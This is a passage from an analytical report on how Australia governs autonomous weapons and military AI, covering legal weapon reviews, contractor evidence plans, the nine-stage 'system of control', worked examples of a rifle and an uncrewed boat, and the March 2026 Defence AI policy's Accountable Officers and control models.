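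The reviewer should look hardest at missed detections. If dust covers half of a red cross and the software does not recognise it, the operator sees no warning and may take that as permission to attack. Additional Protocol I, however, requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Such software could protect many people, but only if its users understand that the absence of an alert is very weak evidence that a target is lawful.

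Athena AI is also only a partial test of the method, because the project helped to produce it. The project began in 2018, and some of its techniques became tools in the 2021 report. Of the article's six authors, Stephen Bornstein worked for Athena AI and four worked for Trusted Autonomous Systems, which had helped to design the product's legal and ethical support. Two of those four, Devitt and Jason Scholz, had written the method. According to the article, the company's reputation for this work led to business growth. The article is good evidence that a small company can follow such a process, but only weak evidence that the process makes a targeting aid safer.

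### Lawful by Design

Roberson and colleagues concluded that the defence industry would need mandates for ethical design, for instance in the rules on buying and testing equipment. Article 36 Legal's Lawful by Design campaign has a similar aim for the law of armed conflict, and calls for evidence of legality at the tender stage. The firm planned to launch the campaign on 12 June 2025. It also helps companies treat legal requirements as part of the design.

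The tender is a good time to ask for this evidence because Defence can still choose between several suppliers. A company that refuses to reveal its error rates can lose the contract, whereas after signature Defence may have to pay for the same information. Bidders with unfinished products could supply results for the current version and a plan for the remaining tests, which is roughly what a LEAPP contains. They could not just attach a certificate, because Australian Defence Magazine notes that no formal certification of compliance exists for companies. The magazine also writes that companies "will need to" show in their tenders how they have dealt with legal risks, but this is probably a hope rather than a current requirement, since it lists persuading the agencies to require this among the initiative's aims.

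The firm has continued to promote the idea to industry. According to Australian Defence Magazine's *Lawful by Design Industry Workshop* (2025), it invited government lawyers, engineers, ethicists and companies to a one-day event with Deakin University's Centre for Law as Protection in Melbourne on 10 October 2025. The programme included applying the law of armed conflict to fictional autonomous weapons.

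Article 36 Legal's commercial interest matters more because Copeland, the initiative's best-known advocate, has also reviewed weapons for Defence. He believes the initiative is the only one of its kind in the English-speaking world and Europe, and possibly anywhere, but he is promoting it, and the LEAPP was an earlier Australian attempt to get legal evidence through contracts. Copeland and Devitt have also written together on Australia's governance of military AI. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small, specialised field, but Defence would need a firm rule that nobody who has advised a company on a product may review that product for the state.

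A tender requirement could also favour large manufacturers with their own lawyers. Roberson and colleagues acknowledge that responsible development can take companies a lot of time and money. Defence could reduce this burden, and companies' need for paid advice, by publishing a standard form and a few completed examples.

### Ethics as paperwork

In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) object that the method does not explain how to turn its facets into requirements. A team that reads "How can AI be trusted?" still has to decide what would count as trustworthy, and it may lack the expertise to do so. They also find that the method does not specify who would check that teams apply it honestly and consistently. They conclude that it doesn't give the officials responsible for AI the specific guidance they need.

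A wider worry about ethics guidance for AI is that engineers may see it as an extra imposed by outsiders, and organisations may adopt superficial measures to look responsible. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2018 study of software engineering students and professional developers, in which those who had read a code of ethics gave much the same survey answers as those who had not. They also warn that purely numerical measures are likely to make compliance superficial. For example, a developer who has to reach 99% accuracy can do so by choosing easy pictures.

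Devitt and colleagues anticipated part of this. They declined to write a single set of principles because existing principles can contradict each other, and they designed the tools to attach a named person to each risk. In their view, paperwork is useful because it makes someone answerable. If a matrix records that the head of data collection promised new test flights in May, a reviewer can check whether they happened. Without the record, the reviewer would have only the company's assurance that it takes ethics seriously.

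Blanchard and colleagues also accept that very detailed guidance fits one case well but is harder to reuse. A general form is therefore acceptable if somebody fills in the details for each weapon. Their criticism applies most strongly to the facets, which a team can answer with good intentions. It applies less to a completed matrix or LEAPP, which contains dates, tests and names that others can check. But the method assigns nobody to check them. Defence Legal is the obvious choice for weapons, though its lawyers would need engineers to help them judge whether a planned test is any good.

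Comparing projects that used the tools with similar projects that did not would answer the critics better. The comparison could count design changes and the faults that testers found later. Neither published application includes such a comparison, and Defence may have too few similar projects for a convincing result.

### The method in 2026

No Defence contract is publicly known to have required a LEAPP. Defence does not publish the full terms of many of its contracts, so such a contract may exist, but the form's unofficial status and undefined threshold make widespread use unlikely. Trusted Autonomous Systems, one of the workshop's sponsors, continued to work on the same problem. According to Defence Connect, it produced a Responsible AI for Defence toolkit for identifying and managing the legal, regulatory and ethical considerations of autonomous systems.

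The Australian Department of Defence left the method off the list of related documents in its March 2026 policy on AI, and gave no reason. The most likely reason is that the method carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the government's views. The list is headed "Related Australian Government documents", and its five entries are strategies, policies, principles and standards that departments or agencies issued as their own. Lack of binding force can't be the reason, because one of the five is a voluntary safety standard. The policy also has its own principles, which it links to the government's 2019 ethics framework and its 2024 policy on AI, so its drafters may have seen no need for the method's facets. They may also have overlooked the method, which is a five-year-old technical report, or thought it out of date.

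The omission matters mainly because the 2026 policy puts nothing in the LEAPP's place and contains no evidence plan for contractors. The policy does require Accountable Officers, the officials who answer for an AI capability at each stage, to document and accept its risks and limitations and pass this information on to their successors. When a company wrote the software, the officer can learn most of those limitations only from the company. She can still require test results in the contract, and a good project officer with early legal advice probably will. Defence could make this routine by finishing the 2021 form, with a clear trigger, a duty to deliver the results as well as the plan, and a copy to Defence Legal.

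## The nine stages of Australia's system of control

Australia described the nine stages of its "system of control" to the Geneva talks in its 2019 working paper. The stages cover both the weapon and the people who use it. The legal review and the contractor's evidence it depends on belong to only one of them.

### The paper and its central claim

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the paper as CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.2. Australia presented it on 25 March 2019. The session's chair had asked how far people already control weapons with autonomous functions "over different stages of their life cycle", which helps to explain why Australia mostly described what it does with its existing weapons and then applied that description to autonomous ones. According to Digital Watch, Australia told the group that its system "incrementally builds upon itself,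 embedding controls into military processes and capability", and that this would ensure accountability and responsibility.

The paper's central claim is that no human needs to exercise control at the moment of attack if the earlier controls are sufficient. According to Sanders, suitable design choices and limits on deployment could allow a fully autonomous weapon to kill people while complying fully with the law of armed conflict, with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

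The claim assumes sufficient controls, and Australia has not shown that any particular set of controls is sufficient. It also concerns only legality. Someone who thinks it wrong to let a machine kill a person could accept the claim and still object to the weapon, although Sanders believes the same system could enforce ethical limits too.

The ADF was soon planning on a similar basis. Vine's (2020) *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* classifies machines partly by what people do while the machines run. In the first three categories, a person controls every function, approves the last step, or watches and can interrupt. In the fourth, "human starts the loop", a person sets the start and end of the task and the machine completes it unsupervised, within limits that meet Australia's legal obligations. Commanders choose the level of control to suit the mission and the risk they can accept,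 and Vine expects humans to remain responsible for what the machine does.

### What happens at each stage

The table gives the nine stage titles as Devitt and Copeland reproduce them from a revised version of the paper. The other columns combine Devitt's summary of the stages in *Meaningful human command* (2023) with Sanders's account and ordinary military practice, so the paper itself may divide the work between neighbouring stages a little differently. Devitt says Australia requires an auditable trail of decisions, and the fourth column lists documents that would normally form one.

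| Stage | What people control | Who decides | Record | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and Policy Framework | What Defence may seek, and why | Government, with Defence's advice | Laws, white papers, strategic reviews | A purpose and its limits |
| 2. Design and Development | Functions, intended theatres, safeguards, the user's controls | Project team and contractor | Requirements and design papers | A design with a stated use |
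| 3. Testing, Evaluation and Review | Reliability and legality | Testers and Defence Legal | Test reports, Article 36 review | Known faults and legal conditions |
| 4. Acceptance, Training and Certification | Entry into service, and who may use the weapon | The service that receives it | Acceptance papers, training records | A weapon with qualified users |
| 5. Pre-deployment Selection | Which weapons go on an operation | Senior commanders, under government guidance | Operational plan | A weapon matched to a place |
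| 6. Weapon Use Parameters | Where, when and against what it may operate | Commanders and their legal advisers | Written operating limits | Limits for this operation |
| 7. Pre-deployment Certification and Training | Whether the unit is ready | Government approves the deployment, commanders certify the unit | Certificates, exercise reports | A unit that has practised with those limits |
| 8. Strategic and Military Controls for the Use of Force | Whether and how to attack | Government and commanders | Rules of engagement, targeting directives, authorisations | An attack, or a decision not to attack |
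| 9. After-Action Evaluation | Whether the result matched the plan | Commanders and investigators | Damage reports, inquiries | Corrections to any earlier stage |

The stages do not always run in order, because people may return to any earlier stage after an evaluation. Sanders notes that the whole process may take decades. An engineer who knew why the design included a safeguard may have retired before a commander first considers switching it off, so the written record matters a great deal.

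### One soldier's rifle

Suppose the Army wants a new rifle. Government strategy already sets out where Australian soldiers may have to fight, and for a rifle the first stage needs little more than that. The project team specifies a weight, a range and a safety catch. Testers fire the rifle in mud, heat and cold, while Defence Legal reviews it, mostly for the injuries its ammunition causes. The Army then accepts the rifle and teaches recruits how to shoot it and when the law forbids them to, and recruits must pass this course before they can carry it.

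Several years later, the government sends a company of soldiers to protect an airfield abroad. Families live along one side of the fence, so the planners choose rifles for that side instead of heavier guns. The commander forbids firing towards the houses. The company rehearses at a copy of the airfield gate before it leaves home. The rules of engagement allow a soldier to shoot someone who is about to kill another person.

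For example, a soldier at night might see a man running at the fence with something long in his hands. She aims, looks again, sees that it is a length of pipe and holds her fire. Earlier stages gave her a good sight, some training and a clear rule, but none of them could have identified the pipe. Even with a poor sight and a vague rule, she might still have looked twice. In the morning the commander reads her report and puts a brighter lamp at that corner of the fence.

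### One uncrewed boat

Suppose the Navy wants an uncrewed boat that carries missiles and attacks enemy warships in a strait. It patrols for days without transmitting, because a radio signal would give away its position, and nobody approves each attack.

Unlike a rifle, the boat raises a question about its own legal status in the first stage. *Some Legal Aspects of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (McLaughlin, 2021) points out that the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew, which must be under regular armed forces discipline. An uncrewed boat may therefore not be a warship. If it is only an auxiliary, the legal category for other government vessels that do a navy's work, it may defend itself but not attack. The government would need a legal position on this before it paid for any missiles.

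In the second stage, the project team makes many of the decisions that the soldier made at the fence. The engineers decide what the software will treat as a warship, how certain the match must be and what happens when it detects something unfamiliar. Sanders suggests using this stage to rule out attacks that would depend on judgements the machine can't make. Proportionality is the obvious example, because the value of a strike changes with the time, the place and the rest of the battle. The team could program the boat not to attack when another vessel is close enough for the explosion to damage it, or when the target is in harbour.

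Devitt wants commanders to take part at this point by discussing the weapon's functions and safeguards with the developers and helping to design the screen they will later use to control it. The officer in charge of the boat needs to know what makes it stop, whereas an infantry officer can safely ignore how engineers designed a rifle's trigger.

The testers in the third stage find, say, that the software mistakes one civilian vessel in 200 for a warship, and the reviewer passes that figure on with her conditions. In the fourth stage, the Army trains the soldier who will choose the rifle's target, whereas the Navy can only certify a version of the boat's software and train the people who launch the boat. Devitt thinks those people need practice in reasoning about probabilities, preferably in simulations they can slow down and repeat.

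The fifth and sixth stages affect the outcome more for the boat than they did for the rifle. Suppose planners choose a strait through which 40 civilian vessels pass each day, and the commander sets a five-day patrol. The boat then meets about 200 civilian vessels. If it meets each one once and attacks everything it classifies as a warship, the commander should expect it to attack one civilian vessel. On a 12-hour patrol it would meet only about 20, and the expected number would fall to 0.1, or an average of one wrong attack in every ten patrols.

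Before the boat leaves, its operators practise launching it, recalling it and responding if they lose track of it. As with the soldier, the government then approves the rules of engagement and the commander gives an authorisation. The soldier's commander authorised her to decide whether to attack, but the boat's commander authorises every attack of the patrol in advance, without knowing which ships will come. If the two governments agree on a ceasefire on the third day, an officer can tell the soldier within minutes. The boat will continue its patrol unless its designers gave it a receiver for a recall signal, which it could use without revealing its position.

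The soldier can explain afterwards what she saw, but the boat's operators have only its recordings, and may lose even those if the enemy sinks it. Anything the evaluation finds applies to every boat with the same software, so one report could take a whole fleet out of service. This is an advantage of machines over people, but only if someone reads the report before the next patrol.

The main difference is that the soldier firing the rifle makes the final judgement, which can make up for weak earlier controls. With the boat, a fault that gets through design, testing and the setting of limits will probably take effect. Australia's claim that earlier controls can be sufficient therefore holds only if those controls are much better for the boat than for the rifle.

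### What is law, what is practice and what is new

Only some of the system is legally required. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the review in the third stage, and the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions govern the decisions in the eighth. The Protocol also requires states to teach their forces the law, which makes part of the training compulsory. The Geneva Conventions require states to prosecute the gravest violations, so Australia could not skip an investigation into a suspected war crime.

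Much of the rest is military practice that the law doesn't require, such as publishing a white paper, certifying a unit before it travels and writing targeting directives. Armed forces do these things to win battles and to keep soldiers from shooting the wrong people. Australia could also rearrange its nine stages without breaking any rule, since the 2019 paper is a working paper and not a treaty commitment.

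According to Sanders, the approach is not novel and only reframes the way armed forces already buy and deploy weapons. The stages do describe existing practice, but Australia uses them for a new purpose, to argue about what the law requires when nobody is present as a weapon fires. Nobody previously had to argue that a soldier's training counts as human control of her rifle, because the soldier was there when it fired.

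By November 2020, more than a year after the Geneva paper, the ADF had not worked out what each stage should do differently for an autonomous system. Vine wrote that month that the effects of autonomous systems on policy, doctrine, the workforce and the capability life cycle still needed detailed study.

### The parallel with targeting

Sanders compares the system of control with the ADF's six-step targeting process, which builds the rules on the conduct of hostilities into the planning and execution of an attack. The comparison is probably the best defence of the model. Suppose an air force bombs a command post. Analysts find the building, specialists choose a bomb, a lawyer gives advice and a commander approves the strike. The pilot releases the bomb from a great height and sees little more than a grey square on a screen, so she cannot tell whether the building is a command post or a school.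 Yet hardly anyone would say the attack was outside human control, and most people would be alarmed if the pilot relied on her own view instead of the analysts' work.

If several people can share control of one attack over several days, it is hard to say exactly why none of them could do their part a few weeks earlier. A rule that counted only the last human act would also give too much weight to pressing the button, which may be the least informed act.

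However, everyone in the targeting process has considered that particular building, whereas in the boat's case nobody considers the particular ship, only the strait and the type of vessel. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, made the related point to the expert group that uses of force involving the same weapon functions can still need different kinds of human control. A counterattack, for example, requires somebody to understand the situation at the source of the enemy fire and make a legal judgement before using force.

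A defender of the model can reply that the boat's commander does judge a situation when she limits the patrol to certain hours, waters and classes of ship. McLaughlin's view partly supports this reply. He thinks the key legal issue is whether a weapon can distinguish civilians from combatants, not whether it is under "meaningful human control". Objects at sea are large and fairly few. A passenger liner doesn't look like a warship, and if the enemy starts using it as a troop carrier, someone can change its entry in a database of known ships. McLaughlin worries much more about a fully autonomous weapon in a town full of civilians.

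Australia's claim is therefore quite plausible for a short patrol in waters where the commander knows roughly what the boat will meet. The claim weakens as the patrol gets longer and as more civilians enter the area, because the commander's judgement at launch then covers less of what happens. The 2019 paper gives no obvious point at which the claim fails.

### Easy to adopt, and easy to adopt badly

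Sanders finds two strengths in the system, each of which is also a weakness. The first is that it describes how modern armed forces already buy weapons and use force. They can comply easily and at little extra cost, and the people who have to apply the system already understand it. But armed forces may adopt it superficially for the same reason. Sanders expects the system to fail if nobody devotes resources to the special problems of autonomy or looks at how the whole system deals with them.

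Building on existing procedures is a strength, because new ones often fail when busy people have to learn them from scratch. The Canberra Working Group, made up of scholars and practitioners who met in Canberra in April 2019, supports this approach in *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS*, published by E-International Relations. The group points out that several states use the same control procedures for remotely piloted aircraft as for aircraft with a pilot on board. It expects an autonomous aircraft to need the same essential checks with small changes. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) similarly examine eight mechanisms that armed forces already use and show how these could govern military AI throughout its life.

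The comparison with drones is less useful than it seems. A remotely piloted aircraft moves the pilot elsewhere, but the pilot still chooses the target, so the checks on the airframe, the fuel and the mission can stay the same. An autonomous aircraft removes the person those checks relied on, so the changes may be few but still include the hardest part of the system.

An old checklist can easily lead to an approval that means little. If the uncrewed boat carried ordinary missiles, it could have passed Defence's 2005 review form, which had no questions about accuracy or surroundings. The project could then have reported the third stage as complete, and by a count of completed stages the boat would have appeared as well controlled as a rifle.

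Defence has since changed that stage with its 2024 review guide, which counts against the fear that Australia would only relabel its existing practice. It is much harder to tell whether the other eight stages have changed as much, for example whether commanders now receive error rates when they set a weapon's limits. The changes would also cancel much of the saving that makes the system attractive, because testing thousands of vehicles or ships is expensive.

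### Approved by everyone, answered for by nobody

The second strength is that people check a weapon's legality throughout its life, so the assessment takes account of everything likely to affect its use. But responsibility may spread so widely that nobody holds it when something goes wrong. Sanders warns that people may assume that legal compliance is "someone else's problem". That would undermine accountability, which Australia told the Geneva meeting the system would secure.

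The boat example shows how this can happen without anybody behaving badly. The testers accept an error rate of one in 200, which may be better than a tired lookout would manage. The planners accept a busy strait because the enemy uses it. The commander accepts a five-day patrol because a shorter one would miss most of the warships. Each decision is defensible, but together they bring the expected number of attacks on civilian vessels to one, which nobody approved. Sanders says the system's success will depend partly on understanding how each accepted risk adds to the overall risk. For the boat, that means multiplying the error rate, the daily traffic and the length of the patrol, each of which is held by a different office.

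Several checks are much safer than one only if they are independent, and the checks in a weapon's life cycle rarely are. If four independent checks each miss one dangerous fault in ten, only one fault in 10,000 gets past all of them. If the last three consist mainly of reading the first one's report, about one in ten gets through. Giving later stages their own evidence, such as a short trial in the actual strait, would improve safety more than adding another approval.

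Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Devitt and Copeland observe that when many people share a decision, each can exercise authority and each can make a mistake. They cite the "moral crumple zone", in which the operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The officer who launched the boat is the easiest person to identify after a disaster, but she may never have seen the test report.

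Devitt gives three usual conditions of moral responsibility: a person must be free to decide, know the circumstances and be able to act on her intentions. In the boat's case, the testers know the error rate but don't choose the strait. The commander chooses the patrol but may not know the error rate, and she can't intervene after the launch. It is possible that nobody meets all three conditions, even though each is true of somebody.

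One defence is that responsibility for a rifle's use is also spread among many people, and the law can still deal with it. Nobody prosecutes the designer of a safety catch when a soldier murders a prisoner. States are also responsible under international law for what their armed forces do, so Australia would be responsible for the boat's attack however many officials had signed for it. This helps the victims' government, which can claim against a single state, but it does less to deter careless individuals. The comparison with the rifle also works only because the soldier is an obvious person to hold responsible.

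A better defence is that the system can identify the people responsible. Devitt proposes that a commander should sign an "advance control directive" before anyone launches a weapon that people can't contact during its mission. The idea is modelled on medical directives, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. The military version would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out and the risks the commander will accept. It would also distinguish the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorised, and require records for later evaluation. More senior commanders would have to understand the directives for the weapons under their command and accept ultimate responsibility.

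The directive would combine the earlier stages in one document while someone can still say no. A commander who had to write down the error rate, the traffic and the length of the patrol would probably notice the risk they create together. Devitt argues that a commander who receives only part of the relevant information is not really deciding freely, so withholding the test report would undermine the directive.

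She acknowledges the analogy's weakness. There is plenty of evidence that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, since conditions near the end of life change quickly and few families discuss every possibility. War is at least as unpredictable. But a machine will not depart from an agreed plan on a whim, and commanders can restrict it to the few situations they have planned for. The directive seems most useful for the boat's short patrol and least useful where commanders would most like to avoid writing one. Defence's 2026 policy more simply names one Accountable Officer at each stage, but that doesn't by itself make anyone do the multiplication.

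### The missing standards

Sanders's remaining criticism is that the stages lack legal standards. Engineers can measure whether software classifies 199 out of 200 civilian vessels correctly, but somebody must first decide whether 199 is enough. Many governments have published principles for military AI, and engineering bodies have published technical standards, but little policy connects the two. Sanders reports that people from government, universities and industry reached a similar view at a University of Queensland conference. They found the system useful for thinking about control, but wanted it to specify what the machine must achieve and which legal processes Defence may delegate to the machine.

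For the boat, this means deciding how reliably the software must turn sensor data into a correct match, whether it can abort an attack when another vessel comes too close, and which judgements a person must make in real time because no program could allow for the circumstances. The operating limits, rules of engagement and targeting directive must also include the reviewer's conditions, in more detail than a rifle would need.

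Ordinary weapons can be used without such figures because a trained person with a legal duty fires them, but nobody has that role with the boat. States can also write exact standards, as they did in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Sanders believes the answer will largely be a national policy decision about how much legal risk to accept. Governments may not want to make that decision in public, because they would be admitting how many mistakes they will tolerate.

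If the government doesn't decide, the choice is left to whoever is on duty. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, describes an officer who has ninety seconds to make that choice before authorising a strike, with no stated standard, doctrine or procedure to rely on. The strike goes well because the method she improvises happens to be right, but the next commander's might not be. The article discusses Defence's AI policy of March 2026, so the gap Sanders described in 2024 was still a complaint within the Army after that policy appeared.

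Suppose the government set a standard that the boat may not go on a patrol if the expected number of attacks on civilian vessels is above 0.01. With software that mistakes one civilian vessel in 200 for a target, the boat could meet only two civilian vessels. In a strait with 40 a day, that allows a patrol of 72 minutes, which would be useless to the Navy. To patrol for five days, the boat would need software that mistakes no more than one in 20,000, or a person to confirm each attack. With such a standard, the project team could have known this before it wrote the first requirement, and the commander would not have to work it out on the night of the launch.

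## Who answers for an autonomous system, and what limits it in service

The Australian Department of Defence has not published an acceptable error rate for a weapon like the uncrewed boat. Since March 2026, however, its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* has required a named official to answer for every AI system the department uses. The policy covers systems ranging from maintenance software to weapons, and applies from the first research until disposal.

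The policy is eleven pages long and mostly states what Defence wants to achieve, so a project officer or commander who needs instructions has to work them out from it.

### Three requirements and five principles

The first requirement is lawfulness under both human rights law and international humanitarian law. For a weapon, this includes early legal advice on the Article 36 review. The second is to follow five principles, and the third is to apply controls in proportion to the risk. Software that could lead somebody to kill a civilian therefore needs far more checking than software that orders spare tyres. An officer can't compromise lawfulness to save money or time, but she has a lot of discretion over how much control to apply to each risk.

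The table applies the principles to an invented drone that finds armoured vehicles and proposes them to an operator as targets.

| Principle | What the policy asks | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable | Informed judgement and care, and an identifiable official behind every outcome | A named officer answers if a unit destroys a bus on the drone's advice |
| Bias and harm mitigation | A design that lets people detect, correct and reduce the harm they can reasonably anticipate | Engineers find out which civilian vehicles the software mistakes most often |
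| Explainable | A traceable link between what goes into the system and what comes out | The operator can see the picture behind each proposal |
| Human-centric | Attention to the planned, likely and potential impact on people | The assessment covers the farmers below as well as the soldiers |
| Reliable and secure | Reliable performance in well-defined use cases, and provision for failure | The team specifies terrain and targets, and what the drone does when the enemy jams it |

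The fourth principle improves on the 2021 ethical risk matrix, which rated risks to the project, because it requires officers to consider the impact on people. But they only have to consider it, and the policy doesn't specify how much harm would be too much.

The third principle may not suit software that adapts quickly. *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force*, published in The Strategist, asks how traceability and accountability would work for electronic warfare (EW), in which forces jam and deceive each other's radars and radios. It proposes basing accountability on testing and supervision instead. The fifth principle's "well-defined use cases" could cause similar trouble, since the US Army dropped its detailed specifications for EW equipment in February and asked companies to propose solutions to broad problems. Looser rules seem reasonable for a jammer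 but would be a mistake for a weapon that selects targets, because the legal review depends on knowing where the force will use the weapon and against what.

### The Accountable Officer

The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who oversee a type of equipment and are usually far from the soldier who approves an attack. The officer may delegate authority and responsibility down the chain of command if she documents it, but she remains accountable. Other officials also remain accountable for their own decisions after they hand the system on. This partly solves the problem of responsibility being shared so widely that nobody holds it, because an investigator can at least start with a named person.

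The policy doesn't define what being accountable for an outcome involves. The officer might lose her post or might only have to explain herself to a superior. She would probably not face prosecution for an error she could not have foreseen, because a departmental policy can't create a crime. The Cove invokes command responsibility, which it bases on Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which require commanders to prevent and deal with breaches by their subordinates. Command responsibility is hard to apply when software makes the mistake, because software is not a subordinate who can break the law, but it is easier to apply if a commander knew that her operators approved whatever the software proposed and did nothing to stop them.

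Under the policy, nobody can transfer accountability to a technology. A machine could still make a decision for which an officer answers, because the policy uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI, which counts "decisions" among the things an AI system can produce. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, went further at the UN Security Council in September 2025, saying that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". Byrne (2026) quoted her in *Red Lines & AI Warfare* a month before the policy appeared and wondered whether it would include that red line. The policy doesn't, at least in those words. The two positions are compatible if the decision that counts is the commander's order to launch. But then Wong's promise would also permit the uncrewed boat to sink ships that nobody had looked at, which is probably not what most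 of her listeners understood.

### One handover

The policy requires a documented transfer whenever the Accountable Officer changes, and gives the move from acquisition into service as an example. Suppose the drone in the table is about to reach the Army. In daylight tests over open farmland, its software wrongly flagged 1% of civilian vehicles as military. Nobody has tested it at night or in towns. An operator approves each attack over a video link. The outgoing officer ought to write down:

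- what the drone is for, in enough detail to show when somebody is using it for something else
- each known risk, including the 1% figure and the conditions of the tests
- the limitations, including the missing tests at night and in towns
- the controls, such as the conditions from the legal review and the training that operators need
- the control model, meaning what the operator sees, how long she has, how she cancels an attack and what happens if the link fails
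- any authority she has delegated, and to whom

The policy requires every item except the first in some form, but its fifth principle is hard to apply without the first. The outgoing officer has to accept the risks as well as list them, and communicate them before the transfer.

Every Accountable Officer must "document and accept" the risks, including one who takes over from another. The policy gives the incoming officer no explicit right to refuse or to demand more tests. She may be under pressure by then, because a unit is waiting for its drones and the money for testing has probably run out. A sensible officer would read the list of documented risks before the last acquisition payment, while Defence can still make requests of the manufacturer. The outgoing officer remains accountable for any risk she knew about and left out. But if nobody tested the drone at night and nobody noticed the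 omission, the new officer takes on a risk that isn't on the list.

Six months later, the Army sends the drones to a coastal town where the enemy jams the video link. The commander asks whether they can attack without an operator's approval inside a small area, which would change both the use case and the control model. The policy has no specific rule for a changed use case, but it requires the drone to perform reliably in well-defined use cases, and nobody has defined this one. The Accountable Officer must also make sure that the control model is appropriate, and staff must seek legal advice as required throughout the system's life. The commander therefore probably has to wait while testers fly the drone over a similar town, a lawyer decides whether the old review still holds, and the officer records and accepts a different set of risks.

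A transfer has to be documented only when the officer changes. If the same officer is still in post, she could use a short email to approve a commander's request to use the system outside its written use case, or she might never hear of the request. Defence could close this gap by treating any such use as a new handover, even if the same person signs twice.

Changes to the software cause the same difficulty more often. In Powell's *We must adapt for AI warfare, expert warns*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, urges Defence to buy AI by building prototypes and improving them in rapid cycles. This may well produce better software, but a handover document could be out of date within weeks. The Cove calls on Defence to publish a trigger for a new legal review when somebody updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a targeting aid. Its example of a sudden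 replacement is the US government's break with the AI company Anthropic. An executive order terminated the company's federal contract in February 2026. If a force has to change suppliers suddenly, its screens and operators stay the same, but its old test results are for a different model.

### Choosing a control model

The policy's examples of control models include direct human oversight and supervision, with a person in or on the loop. In human-machine teaming, a person and a machine presumably share a task. In machine-machine teaming, machines work together, as when one drone finds a vehicle and another attacks it.

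The Accountable Officer must ensure that the teaming model suits the system's purpose, capabilities and limitations, and that users are trained in proportion to the risk. The policy sets no minimum level of human involvement for weapons. It lists machine-machine teaming as an example and does not require a person to approve an attack, so an officer could choose that model for a weapon if the law allowed it and the officer judged the controls adequate. This is consistent with Australia's 2019 position that enough earlier control can make control at the moment of attack unnecessary.

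The Cove notes that American policy requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while British policy requires "appropriate human oversight". Both phrases are open to interpretation, but The Cove complains that Australia's published doctrine sets no such standard. It argues that in practice Australian commanders work to whatever standard a partner has built into its targeting tool. Since Australia's policy covers AI "for use by Defence", an Australian official presumably has to answer for the partner's tool as well, and accept the risks of software they may not be able to inspect.

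The name of a control model is also a poor guide to how much control people have. People under pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendations, which psychologists call automation bias. According to press reports that Israel disputes, Israeli personnel approved the Lavender system's recommendations after about twenty seconds each, although this formally kept a human in the loop. The record should therefore include how often operators reject wrong proposals in tests. If they reject hardly any, the officer has in effect chosen a model in which the machine decides.

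### Limits on an operation

The policy describes control measures in general terms, as layers of policies, processes, training and procedures, which include testing, continuing assurance, reporting, and reviews after incidents. It does not mention rules of engagement, limits on area or time, or a way to abort an attack. Commanders rely on ordinary military orders for what the policy does not cover.

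A targeting directive is more detailed than the rules of engagement. It typically states who may approve each kind of target, how much expected civilian harm a commander may accept before asking a superior, and which places are off limits. For an autonomous system, somebody has to turn each instruction into a setting or reserve it for a person. A list of hospitals is easy to enter as coordinates, but an order to ask the general when more than five civilians might die is hard to turn into a setting unless the machine can estimate the number or detect when to stop and ask.

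A limit on area reduces the number of civilian objects the weapon meets, but it works only if the weapon can determine its position correctly. An enemy can send false satellite navigation signals that lead it out of its permitted area undetected. The designers therefore need a second way of determining its position, and a rule that it stops attacking when the two disagree. A limit on time keeps the weapon from acting on old intelligence or continuing after its orders change. Limits on target type depend on the software's ability to recognise the type.

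Commanders can also limit the number of attacks a weapon makes before a person looks at the results. Otherwise a weapon that mistakes one kind of tractor for a tank may attack several tractors in a morning. Limits on area and time don't prevent this if the tractors are all in the same village.

A drone needs a default action for when its link fails and the operator can no longer abort the attack. It can go home, carry on or fall harmlessly to the ground. Going home is safest for civilians, but an enemy could then drive off every drone with a jammer, so commanders will want to change the setting to carry on. The officer who writes the control model ought to expect this and specify who may change the setting. Even when the link works, an attack can be cancelled only up to a certain point, and an operator who sees a child near a vehicle two seconds before impact may have no way to stop the missile.

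Operators and commanders need to practise with these limits, and The Cove proposes five procedures that units could try without waiting for Defence doctrine. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the origin of its data, and the commander would repeat each one. Staff would flag recommendations that rest on doubtful data. A second authority would have to agree when the risk exceeds a set level. The legal officer would work through five set questions, including whether Australia's own rules of engagement allow the strike, regardless of the standard the partner's tool reflects. A record of every strike that began with an AI recommendation would be sent for review.

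In The Cove's scenario, the commander has ninety seconds and the lawyer has thirty. Asking five questions would leave six seconds for each, including the commander's reply, and consulting a second authority would take more time. The procedures are realistic only if the unit has prepared most of the answers before the recommendation arrives, for example by finding out that evening where the partner's data came from. Otherwise the commander has to let the target go, and The Cove reminds officers that they "can say no".

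The proposed record is probably the most useful of the five because it covers successful strikes as well as incidents. The policy requires reviews after incidents, but a force can't calculate its error rate by investigating only its mistakes. The record should also include recommendations that operators rejected, since these show whether operators are catching errors. The records would have to reach the Accountable Officer, who must monitor and report on how people detect and correct harm. That officer may work in a different branch from the unit that keeps the records.

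The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) recommends similar checks at the level of government, including thresholds at which a system must wait for human review and audits of important decisions that people make with AI's help. The article warns that AI that speeds up warnings is an advantage in routine operations, but in a crisis, over Taiwan for example, it could push leaders into decisions before they understand what is happening. *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, an Asia-Pacific Leadership Network policy brief by the same author, would also delay authorisation of higher-risk AI until Defence's data met set standards. This would be a useful condition for weapons, because a drone working from two units' conflicting maps could obey every limit and still attack the wrong building.

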